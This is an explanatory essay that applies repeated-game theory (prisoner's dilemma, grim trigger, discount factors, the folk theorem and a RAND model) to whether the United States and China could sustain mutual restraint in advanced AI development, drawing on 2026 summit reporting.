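# The shadow of the future and mutual AI restraint between the United States and China

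## What are the United States and China being asked to limit, and who would enforce it?

In game theory, the shadow of the future is how much the expectation of future dealings affects a choice made today. A shopkeeper who hopes to see a customer again has a reason not to overcharge her, even without police or courts. Political scientists use the same idea to explain why rival states sometimes keep their agreements, though no government stands above them. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because the United States and China lead the world in building it, each worries about the other's progress, and many researchers want both to hold back. Here, restraint means keeping to agreed limits on developing or deploying advanced AI, and racing means pressing ahead without regard to them.

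### What the limits would cover

The proposals fall into roughly four kinds. One is a cap on training compute, which would forbid any training run above a set number of arithmetic operations. People who design agreements like this approach because large runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which an inspector can in principle measure. The European Union already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to decide which models are subject to extra legal duties, but it does not ban larger runs.

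A pause at a capability level would halt development once models could do a specified dangerous task, such as running AI research without people, until safeguards were adequate. Slower deployment would delay a model's release or wide use, for instance until it had passed agreed tests, but would not restrict training. Military rules would govern only how armed forces use AI, and the usual demand is that a person make the gravest decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

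Limits on development pose the harder problem because of what a state could gain by cheating. Secretly breaking a compute cap may give it a lead in the technology itself, and whatever advantages that lead brings, while secretly breaking a military rule gives it an edge only in a war that may never come.

### What exists in December 2026

On 24 September 2026 Xi met Donald Trump at the White House, and their governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The two official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, where China's State Council wrote "AI".

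Neither text commits anyone to build less. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) that Xi wanted the two sides to continue the dialogue and prevent misuse together, and that he insisted on human control of AI. He also wanted them to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which reads like a complaint about American chip controls.

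The incident channel is the more concrete of the two arrangements, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody has made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel could still help a later agreement on limits, because a state that can ask before it retaliates is less likely to punish an accident as if it were a breach. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that a malfunctioning AI system may look like a deliberate attack, and that AI-enabled systems act so fast that governments have little time to work out which it was.

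US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he looked forward to exchanges on how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same report. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes clear that the US-China dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

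Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The market-news site BigGo Finance (2026) reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". That phrase does not appear in the account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong (2026). In Xinhua's account, Xi calls for closer communication and coordination against the security risks of AI, and Trump lists "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

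The nearest thing to an actual limit came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua's account mentions human control in general but not military decisions. The scope of the agreement also depends on what "major" and "involved" mean. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

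The two countries kept competing throughout. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at a known gap in its export controls, which let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries' data centres. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. The ban on selling China the most advanced American chips remains. The best chip it can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent called the H200 second-tier and said that Chinese firms were ordering few of them while they try to build their own supply.

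The United States imposes the chip controls on China but accepts no limit on its own AI development, so they are not mutual restraint. They do give some idea of how hard a compute cap would be to enforce. Tang reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, has drawn American scrutiny, and that many US lawmakers think the rules are full of loopholes.

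Some restraint has come from companies. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they were slowing parts of their work, as ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). These American firms were limiting only their own laboratories, and neither Chinese firms nor the Chinese government had to do anything in return. Anthropic's Dario Amodei acknowledged this when he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

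The two countries have no binding limit on AI development, and close observers do not expect one soon. Xiao thinks sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic and would start with narrow technical exchanges. Others see some value in regular contact itself. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September emphasis on working-level contact looked like an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

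### Why no outsider could enforce a limit

If the two governments signed a cap on training compute and one of them broke it, the other could try to bring a case before the International Court of Justice. The court hears disputes between states only where both have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. Even a judgment would be hard to enforce, because the United Nations Security Council is the body that can act when a state ignores one, and both countries hold a veto there.

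Both countries have defied international rulings against them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea rejected China's main claims in the South China Sea. China declared the award void and kept its positions there.

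Other countries have some leverage, because the most advanced chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan and the machines that print their circuits come from one Dutch company. But the Netherlands has tightened its exports to China largely in step with Washington, and Taiwan depends on American arms. Beijing would not accept either as an enforcer, and Washington would not need to fear either. An international inspectorate might be better at detecting breaches, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for diverted nuclear material, but punishing them would still fall to the American and Chinese governments.

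Neither country has shown much sign of wanting anyone else to enforce limits on AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

International law lets a party respond in kind to a breach but provides no enforcer. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when one party to a two-party treaty commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. If that prospect is bad enough for both sides, neither breaches. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. Inspectors and hotlines can support the agreement, but the threat that deters a breach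 has to come from the parties themselves.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Whether a side gains by keeping an agreement depends on what each side gets from each combination of choices. The standard way to lay this out is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Each suspect does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet.

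In the AI version, each state chooses between restraint and racing without knowing what the other has chosen. A state's payoff is T if it races alone, R if both are restrained, P if both race, and S if it is restrained alone. The usual illustrative numbers are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell of the table, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China restrained | China races |
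|---|---|---|
| **United States restrained** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same holds for China. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained themselves.

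It is a Nash equilibrium for both states to race, meaning that neither can do better by changing its own choice while the other keeps racing. A state that switched to restraint alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state can go from 3 to 5 by breaching while the other complies. This immediate gain, T − R, is called the temptation, and it equals 2 here.

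Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI. If the game is played once, any payoffs with T above R, R above P and P above S give the same result, so the exact numbers hardly matter. The two governments' statements give mixed evidence about whether they rank the outcomes that way. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News, which implies a very high T. Amodei's worry about Chinese companies pulling ahead is a worry about S. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe. If racing makes a catastrophe likely, P is low. T may also be lower than it looks, because a state that races alone can still lose control of what it builds.

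### The coordination game

If that danger is large enough, the game becomes a coordination game, often called a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to do what it expects the other to do. For example, if R, P and S stay at 3, 1 and 0 but the risk of an accident lowers T from 5 to 2, a state that expects the other to be restrained gets 3 from restraint and 2 from racing. If it expects the other to race, it gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one with both states restrained and one with both racing.

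Whether restraint is the better choice now depends on how much each state trusts the other. If a state believes the other will be restrained with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. Restraint is therefore worth more when *q* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 4*q* + 1, so racing is worth more however much the state trusts the other. Two governments that agreed about each other's character could still make different choices about AI if one thought it was in this game and the other thought it was in a prisoner's dilemma.

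States can escape the prisoner's dilemma because they interact repeatedly. With the numbers above, a state that breaches gains 2 extra in the current round, but if the other side responds by racing, it loses 2 (the difference between R and P) in every later round. Players who care enough about those later rounds can therefore sustain restraint, a result game theorists call the folk theorem. This requires that the later rounds happen and that the injured side can still retaliate in them. AI puts both conditions in doubt, because some people expect the winner of the race to gain a lead so large that nobody could punish it afterwards, while others dispute that any such lead is possible. It is therefore unclear whether the threat of future retaliation would deter the United States and China from a breach.

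## How can the prospect of future dealings sustain cooperation?

Whether a state benefits from a breach depends on how much it cares about later rounds, when the other side can retaliate. Game theorists measure this with the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff next round. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 today if it comes next round and 2.43 if it comes the round after.

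### The critical discount factor

The simplest threat to analyse is grim trigger, the strategy of keeping to the limits until the first breach and racing forever after. If both states follow it and neither breaches, each gets R in every round. The total value is R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that breaches gets T once and then P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). It therefore keeps the agreement if

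R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, δ*. For payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, it is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, losing 2 in every later round is equivalent to losing 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 today, which equals the temptation.

The threat also has to be believable, and Schaefer (2023) explains why it is in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Once one player races forever, the other can do no better than race too, so neither has a reason to abandon the punishment. This game has no harsher punishment, because a state can always get at least P by racing. Below 0.5, therefore, no strategy can sustain mutual restraint with these payoffs.

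The threshold δ* changes considerably with the payoffs. If leaders think mutual racing is nearly as good as mutual restraint, say P = 2.5, δ* rises to 0.8. If they prefer mutual racing, no amount of patience will produce restraint. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls that case Deadlock and cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that people who see conflict should check for Deadlock before asking why a common interest went unrealised. The warning applies to AI because nobody has shown that both governments prefer mutual limits to a race.

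The formula does not include S, the payoff from being restrained alone, because the derivation assumes that each state is certain the other is following grim trigger. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres 2023) drops that assumption and lets a player put probability *p* on the other following grim trigger and 1 − *p* on it always defecting. When *p* is 0.5, the threshold becomes (T − R + P − S)/(T − S), which is 0.6 for the payoffs above. If falling behind in AI would be a disaster, say S = −10, the threshold rises to 0.87. Raising *p* to 0.9 then lowers it to 0.62. So talks between the two governments could make restraint easier to sustain, even without changing the payoffs, if they left each government more confident that the other was following grim trigger.

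### What goes into the discount factor

Oye notes that a government may give little weight to the next round because it is impatient or because it doubts that the round will happen. The length of a round also matters. Here, the natural length is the time between a breach and the other side's response, because the cheating side keeps its advantage for that long.

Let *r* be the rate per year at which a state discounts the future out of pure impatience. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the chance per year that the relationship ends, given that it has lasted so far. Let Δ be the lag in years between breach and punishment. Impatience shrinks a payoff Δ years away by a factor of exp(−*r*Δ), and the chance that the relationship survives that long is exp(−*h*Δ). Multiplying the two gives

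δ = exp(−(*r* + *h*)Δ).

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) derived the enforcement condition in this form, with a single discount rate and a lag during which the other state cannot detect or respond to a breach. In the notation used here, restraint holds if (*r* + *h*)Δ is at most ln[(T − P)/(T − R)]. If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, that limit is about 0.69.

The table gives δ for a state with *r* = 0.05 under three hazard rates, which are chosen for illustration rather than estimated. A hazard of 0.1 a year means roughly a 10% chance that the relationship ends within a year, a hazard of 0.5 means 39%, and a hazard of 1 means 63%.

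| Hazard rate per year | δ with a 3-month lag | δ with a 1-year lag | δ with a 2-year lag | Longest lag at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 4.6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 15 months |
| 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 8 months |

Because *r* + *h* and Δ enter δ only as a product, halving the lag Δ raises δ as much as halving *r* + *h*. This helps in designing an agreement, because inspectors and chip monitoring can shorten a lag, while nobody knows how to make a government more patient. Satellites did something similar in the Cold War. The Soviet Union refused to admit American inspectors, but satellite reconnaissance arrived in the early 1960s, and Fearon credits it with making it possible to bargain over missile limits in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I).

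The formula assumes that the end of the relationship cuts off both sides' payoffs, whatever they did before. That may not hold for AI. If a state can bring about the end by racing, and end up ahead when it does, *h* can no longer be treated as just another form of impatience.

### What the folk theorem promises

The folk theorem applies to far more games than the prisoner's dilemma. It got its name because the idea circulated among game theorists before anyone published a proof. James Friedman proved a version in 1971. It covers any pattern of play that gives every player a higher average payoff than a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game does. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields those same average payoffs.

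In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended this result to any feasible payoffs above a lower floor, the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Their version needs an extra technical condition when there are three or more players. In the prisoner's dilemma both floors equal P, so the two theorems cover the same payoffs. Both assume that every player can see what the others have done.

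Many outcomes are sustainable, including mutual restraint in every round and more lopsided arrangements. Suppose both states show restraint for two rounds, the United States races alone in the third, and the pattern repeats. The United States would average 3.67 per round and China would average 2. China would resent this, but 2 is better than the 1 it would get from a permanent race, so patient players could keep to this arrangement.

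Permanent mutual racing is also an equilibrium, however patient the two states are. The folk theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible, but not whether it will happen. Andres points out that passing the threshold still leaves the question of when players will settle on the cooperative equilibrium. Schaefer notes that the threshold has poorly predicted whether people cooperate in laboratory experiments.

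### How hard to punish

Grim trigger makes proofs easy, but it is alarming as policy because one breach, or one accident that looks like a breach, ends restraint for good. A gentler strategy responds to a breach by racing for a fixed number of rounds and then returning to the agreement. Suppose the payoffs are 5 for cheating, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. One round of punishment is never enough, because the cheat gains 2 now and loses only 2 a round later, when it counts for less. Two rounds are enough if the discount factor δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. Most of the deterrent effect comes from the first few rounds, so a reasonably patient state loses little deterrence by agreeing to forgive eventually.

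The best-known alternative is tit-for-tat, which Axelrod (2000) defines as cooperating on the first move and then copying the other player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, a state can breach once and then return to restraint. It gains an extra 2 in the first round but gets 0 instead of 3 in the second, so the breach leaves it no better off if 3δ is at least 2, or δ is at least about 0.67, which is a higher threshold than grim trigger's.

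Tit-for-tat also has a flaw that grim trigger lacks. If both sides follow it exactly, a single breach leaves them taking turns racing alone indefinitely, and each averages about 2.5 per round. A patient state would rather overlook the breach and keep getting 3, so its threat to retaliate is less believable. One fix is to require the offender to accept one round of punishment without retaliating, after which both return to restraint.

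This assumes that governments can tell what counts as a breach and can change course when they see one, and Oye doubted both. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what would violate détente, their effort in the 1970s to ease tensions. Matching the other side's moves is also difficult domestically, because weapons makers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a system even when the rival has cancelled its own. An American or Chinese government that had answered a breach by racing to develop AI might find it similarly hard to persuade its laboratories and armed forces to stop again.

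### A known last round

If the agreement runs for exactly ten rounds and both states know it, both will race in the tenth because they have no future cooperation left to protect. In the ninth, both know that the tenth will be a race whatever they do, so the threat of racing in the tenth deters nothing and they race in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction and the resulting collapse unravelling, which happens however patient the players are.

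Oye thought the objection mattered little in international politics where, unlike in an experiment, no one sets the last round in advance. Governments know that their dealings will end, but generally not when. As long as another round is likely enough, a breach today puts future cooperation at risk. Axelrod says players have an incentive to reciprocate because they don't know when the game will end. In the formula above, *h* includes this uncertainty.

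Fearon was similarly unworried, because unravelling requires both sides to know the final date and each to know that the other knows it, and small departures from that assumption can preserve cooperation. But uncertainty about the end date does not always prevent unravelling. If both governments were sure the game would end by 2040, backward induction could start from 2040, even if the game might end sooner.

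### How the idea reached international relations

Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, brought these ideas to a wide audience in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited game theorists and others to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won a tournament of 14 entries and then another of 62, even though entrants in the second knew the results of the first. Axelrod also described soldiers in the First World War who faced the same enemy unit for months and came to avoid shooting to kill, without any agreement, because they expected reprisals.

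Oye's article opened a 1985 special issue of *World Politics* that applied this thinking to states. He explained cooperation by the payoffs, the shadow of the future and the number of players. Two is the easiest number, because retaliation then falls only on the offender. He also set two conditions for treating a situation as a repeated game. States must expect to keep dealing with each other, which he thought was nearly always true. The second condition is more restrictive: one round must not change the payoffs of later rounds by much. In his view, routine military budgets come close to meeting it, but a surprise attack does not when the attacker has the advantage.

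Repetition can even discourage cooperation. Oye's example is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. A driver who expects to play again may refuse to swerve now so that the other will give way next time. If a mutual AI race were so dangerous that each state would rather restrain itself alone than have both race, the two governments would be in a similar game, and each might keep racing to build a reputation for never backing down.

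In the concluding essay of the same issue, Axelrod and Robert Keohane listed four things that make the shadow of the future effective: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about others' actions and quick feedback when those actions change. The last two concern information, which states can improve by treaty. They also thought that military and economic affairs differed more in the shadow of the future than in their payoffs, because a successful surprise attack can leave the victim unable to retaliate, while few trade disputes can.

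### Fearon's objection

Fearon argued that this literature had overlooked that two states must choose an agreement before they can enforce one. There are usually many agreements that both would prefer to none. An equal cap on training compute, for instance, might let China catch up, while a freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead. Both governments could prefer either arrangement to a race and still disagree strongly about which to sign.

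In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over two possible deals, one better for each side. Both hold out, and both suffer from the lack of an agreement, until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under grim trigger, in which a single defection ends cooperation permanently. The chosen deal sets the payoffs from cooperation. If the better deal is worth *x* a year to a state and the worse one *y*, then winning the standoff is worth (*x* − *y*)/*r*, where *r* is the annual discount rate.

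As *r* falls towards zero, that prize grows without limit. Each side also loses less by waiting, because a deal next year is worth nearly as much as a deal today. So the patience that makes an agreement enforceable also gives both sides a reason to hold out longer for good terms. In Fearon's numerical example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, measured relative to having no agreement, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. The average delay in the slowest equilibrium is then one year. The same formula gives two years at a discount rate of 5% and five years at 2%.

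Fearon's main historical case is the early nuclear arms race. In a June 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could get, which would make the situation a Deadlock game. Fearon instead read the memo as evidence that Dulles found the race costly but expected the Soviets to give in first. Fearon also found that the main obstacle in SALT I was disagreement over which missiles to count and at what levels. Enforcement was a lesser problem once satellites could do the monitoring.

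The memo is good evidence that Dulles was waiting for better terms, but weaker evidence that a long horizon caused the delay. Fearon acknowledged that leaders' discount rates are very hard to measure, so he instead compared how long states expected different agreements to last. Territorial settlements, which states expect to be permanent, often take decades to reach, while central banks agree quickly on short interventions in currency markets. The pattern fits his theory, but territory and currencies differ in many other ways.

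Fearon also set out a theoretical reply to his own argument. The states in his model can choose between only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually settle on something in between. In standard models that allow such compromises, negotiators settle at once if each side knows how much the other needs an agreement, however patient they are. Long delays can return when each side is unsure of the other's needs, because holding out is a way to show that one can manage without a deal. A compute cap could be set at any level, which should make agreement easier, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to reveal the worst terms it would accept.

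Negotiators can also make the choice of terms matter less. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when the gains from an agreement will last only a short time, because less depends on the terms. This is an argument for AI limits that both sides expect to revise, although a fixed expiry date could bring back the problem of the last round. Deadlines and the embarrassment of public failure may also help. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired.

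Patience may affect who gets the better deal as well as how long it takes to reach one. In *Rewarding Impatience*, Blaydes (2004) used a simple version of Fearon's model to argue that impatience can be a source of bargaining strength. The enforcement condition suggests why. With T = 5 and P = 1, a state whose δ is 0.9 will keep any agreement that gives it at least 1.4 a round, while a state whose δ is 0.6 needs at least 2.6. The patient state may therefore have to offer more to stop the other from cheating. Blaydes also reported that less patient members of the oil cartel OPEC tended to receive better production quotas, up to a point, though the theoretical argument does not depend on the OPEC data. In *A Comment on 'Rewarding Impatience'*, Goodrich (2006) found computer-related errors in the OPEC analysis and reran it with corrections and further controls. Blaydes (2006) replied in *'Rewarding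 Impatience' Revisited*.

Fearon expected states that doubt they could enforce any agreement to discuss how to make monitoring feasible, sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not bargain at all. The American and Chinese promises of dialogue and "minimum guardrails" at the 2026 meetings look much like such vague agreements. Hard bargaining over compute caps may start only once both governments believe a cap could be enforced, so the absence of open quarrels over caps does not show that the terms would be easy to settle.

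A long shadow of the future can also do harm when the outcome of today's conflict changes the two sides' strength tomorrow. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, showed that open conflict can then become more likely as the future becomes more important, because the benefits of winning now last longer. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, examined a related danger, which arises because a state about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Both papers reported laboratory results that supported their models. Fearon argued that tit-for-tat may fail if today's dealings shift the balance of power so far that the injured side can no longer retaliate, and a secret lead in AI might cause such a shift.

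## How does a possible decisive advantage change the calculation?

The best-known argument against limits on AI also starts from Fearon's worry that a cheated state may be unable to retaliate. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would gain a decisive advantage. A lead is decisive when the other side can no longer punish the leader or catch up.

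### The unravelling thesis

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that governments alarmed enough to negotiate about AI would also see how much power it offered, and would each believe that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. He argued that in a close race, any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limits, would be easy and the reward enormous. Each government would also fear that the other was about to try it, so even one with no wish to dominate would have a reason to cheat first.

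He contrasted this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could have overpowered the other by secretly building more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because a country that secretly built a few could threaten everyone else. If a few months' lead in AGI were decisive, he thought, limits on AI would be unstable for the same reason.

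Aschenbrenner applied this mainly to the period around the arrival of superintelligence, but backward induction can extend it to the present. If both governments can foresee a round in which a breach would be decisive, that round works like a known last round. Neither expects the other to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to today. Expecting a decisive advantage could therefore end restraint years before either country had one.

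In January 2026, *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that AGI's first-mover advantage creates a race rather than a stalemate like the nuclear one. The plausibility of such an advantage is disputed, but a government's calculation changes once it believes there is a serious chance of one.

### What changes in the calculation

A decisive advantage could weaken restraint by bringing the end of the game closer, raising the temptation to race, or taking away the victim's power to punish. The payoffs used so far (T = 5 for racing alone, R = 3 for mutual restraint, P = 1 for mutual racing) show how the consequences differ.

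If AGI may soon end the rivalry, the hazard rate (the chance that the game ends before the next round) rises and δ falls. A hazard rate of 50% cuts a δ of 0.95 to about 0.48, just below the critical value of 0.5. δ would fall by this much even if AGI favoured neither side and neither could hasten it by cheating.

A larger prize raises T, the payoff from racing alone. If T is 20 instead of 5, the critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 17/19, or about 0.89. If T is 100, it rises to about 0.98. The critical discount factor never reaches 1, so a sufficiently patient state would still comply, provided that the other state could retaliate against cheating.

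Now leave T at 5 but suppose that, with probability *q*, the victim of a breach can never respond, so that the cheat goes on collecting 5 in every round. Restraint then holds only if

δ(1 − *q*) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5.

A state with a δ of 0.9 complies as long as *q* is below about 0.44. Once *q* passes 0.5, even the most patient state cheats, although the immediate gain from cheating is as small as before.

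AI differs most from nuclear weapons in whether the losing side can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike that disarms the enemy with probability π and otherwise provokes retaliation, which does damage D to the attacker. Ignoring any losses from the attack itself, striking first is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds (1 − π)D/π. If D is 1,000, victory must be worth more than 9,000 when the strike has a 10% chance of success, but only more than about 111 when it has a 90% chance. Submarines and mobile missiles kept π low during the Cold War, but the paper finds no credible second strike in a race to AGI.

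Hunter Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without ever firing them. But if AGI is as powerful as those who fear it believe, he said, building it amounts to using it, and a rival cannot respond by starting to build its own. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes Ash but disputes his conclusion, arguing that a large enough danger of losing control of AGI would turn the race into a coordination game.

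### A breach that might win outright

Suppose a side that breaches wins outright with probability *q*, and winning is worth W = 100 in total. If the breach fails, the other side discovers it and both race forever, as under grim trigger.

With a δ of 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A failed breach is worth 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 14 after discounting. A breach is therefore worth 100*q* + 14(1 − *q*) on average, and restraint holds if this is at most 30. So *q* can be at most 16/86, or about 0.19.

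With a δ of 0.7, restraint is worth 10 and a failed breach about 7.3, so the limit falls to about 0.03. Grim trigger would hold comfortably at this level of patience if there were no prize, since 0.7 is well above the 0.5 threshold, but the prize would lead a government to break the agreement for a 1-in-30 chance of winning. Inspectors would have to convince each government that its own secret programme had almost no chance of success, which is a demanding standard.

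### The RAND model: two worlds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research institute RAND Corporation, presents a more detailed model. Two identical countries each choose once between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, which is positive because it can still adopt the technology.

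If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control.

If A − B = 100, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 10, a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. That increase is worth 20, and subtracting *c* leaves the country 10 ahead. The restrained country loses 20 from its lower chance of winning and another 10 from *c*. If both accelerate, the odds return to 50% and each country is 10 worse off than if neither had. The table gives each country's payoff relative to mutual baseline development, with the American payoff first.

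| | China baseline | China accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **United States baseline** | 0, 0 | −30, 10 |
| **United States accelerated** | 10, −30 | −10, −10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call World 1. It arises when (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) exceeds *c*. If *c* is larger, the countries are in World 2, a coordination game. With *c* = 25, for instance, accelerating alone leaves a country 5 worse off than mutual baseline development, so neither wants to accelerate first.

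In the model, both countries bear the full cost *c* if either one accelerates, so even in World 2 a country that holds back alone avoids no danger and only worsens its odds of winning. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one, which would change the choice. The model also rules out Deadlock by assuming that *c* is positive and the countries are identical, so both always prefer mutual baseline development to mutual acceleration.

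### The RAND model: AGI could arrive in any round

In each round of the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the game continues. If it arrives, the countries get the payoffs above and the game ends. In each round without AGI, they earn interim returns from ordinary AI: C each if both stay at baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. Later payoffs count for less only because the game may have ended by then.

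The average number of rounds without AGI is *p*/(1 − *p*), so mutual baseline development is worth

(A + B)/2 + C*p*/(1 − *p*).

Abraham and colleagues first suppose that each country picks one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives, so neither can punish the other. Restraint then holds in World 1 only if C is greater than F, meaning that a country gains more from ordinary AI by keeping the baseline pace than by accelerating alone.

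Grim trigger does better. If a country breaches once and both accelerate ever after, the breach is worth

(A + B)/2 − *c* + D*p*/(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) + *p*(F − D).

Cancelling what the two expressions share leaves the condition for restraint:

*c* + (*p*/(1 − *p*))(C − D) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) + *p*(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by breaching. The country will incur *c* whenever AGI arrives, because at least one country will always be accelerating from then on, and it gives up the better interim returns of mutual restraint. The right side is what it gains from the breach, namely a head start that matters only if AGI arrives in this round and a one-round bonus from ordinary AI.

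As *p* approaches 0, AGI is almost certain to arrive in the current round. The interim returns drop out, so repetition contributes nothing and the condition reduces to *c* > (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), which separates the two worlds in the one-shot game. If C is greater than D, the left side of the full condition grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, so restraint holds however large the first-mover advantage is.

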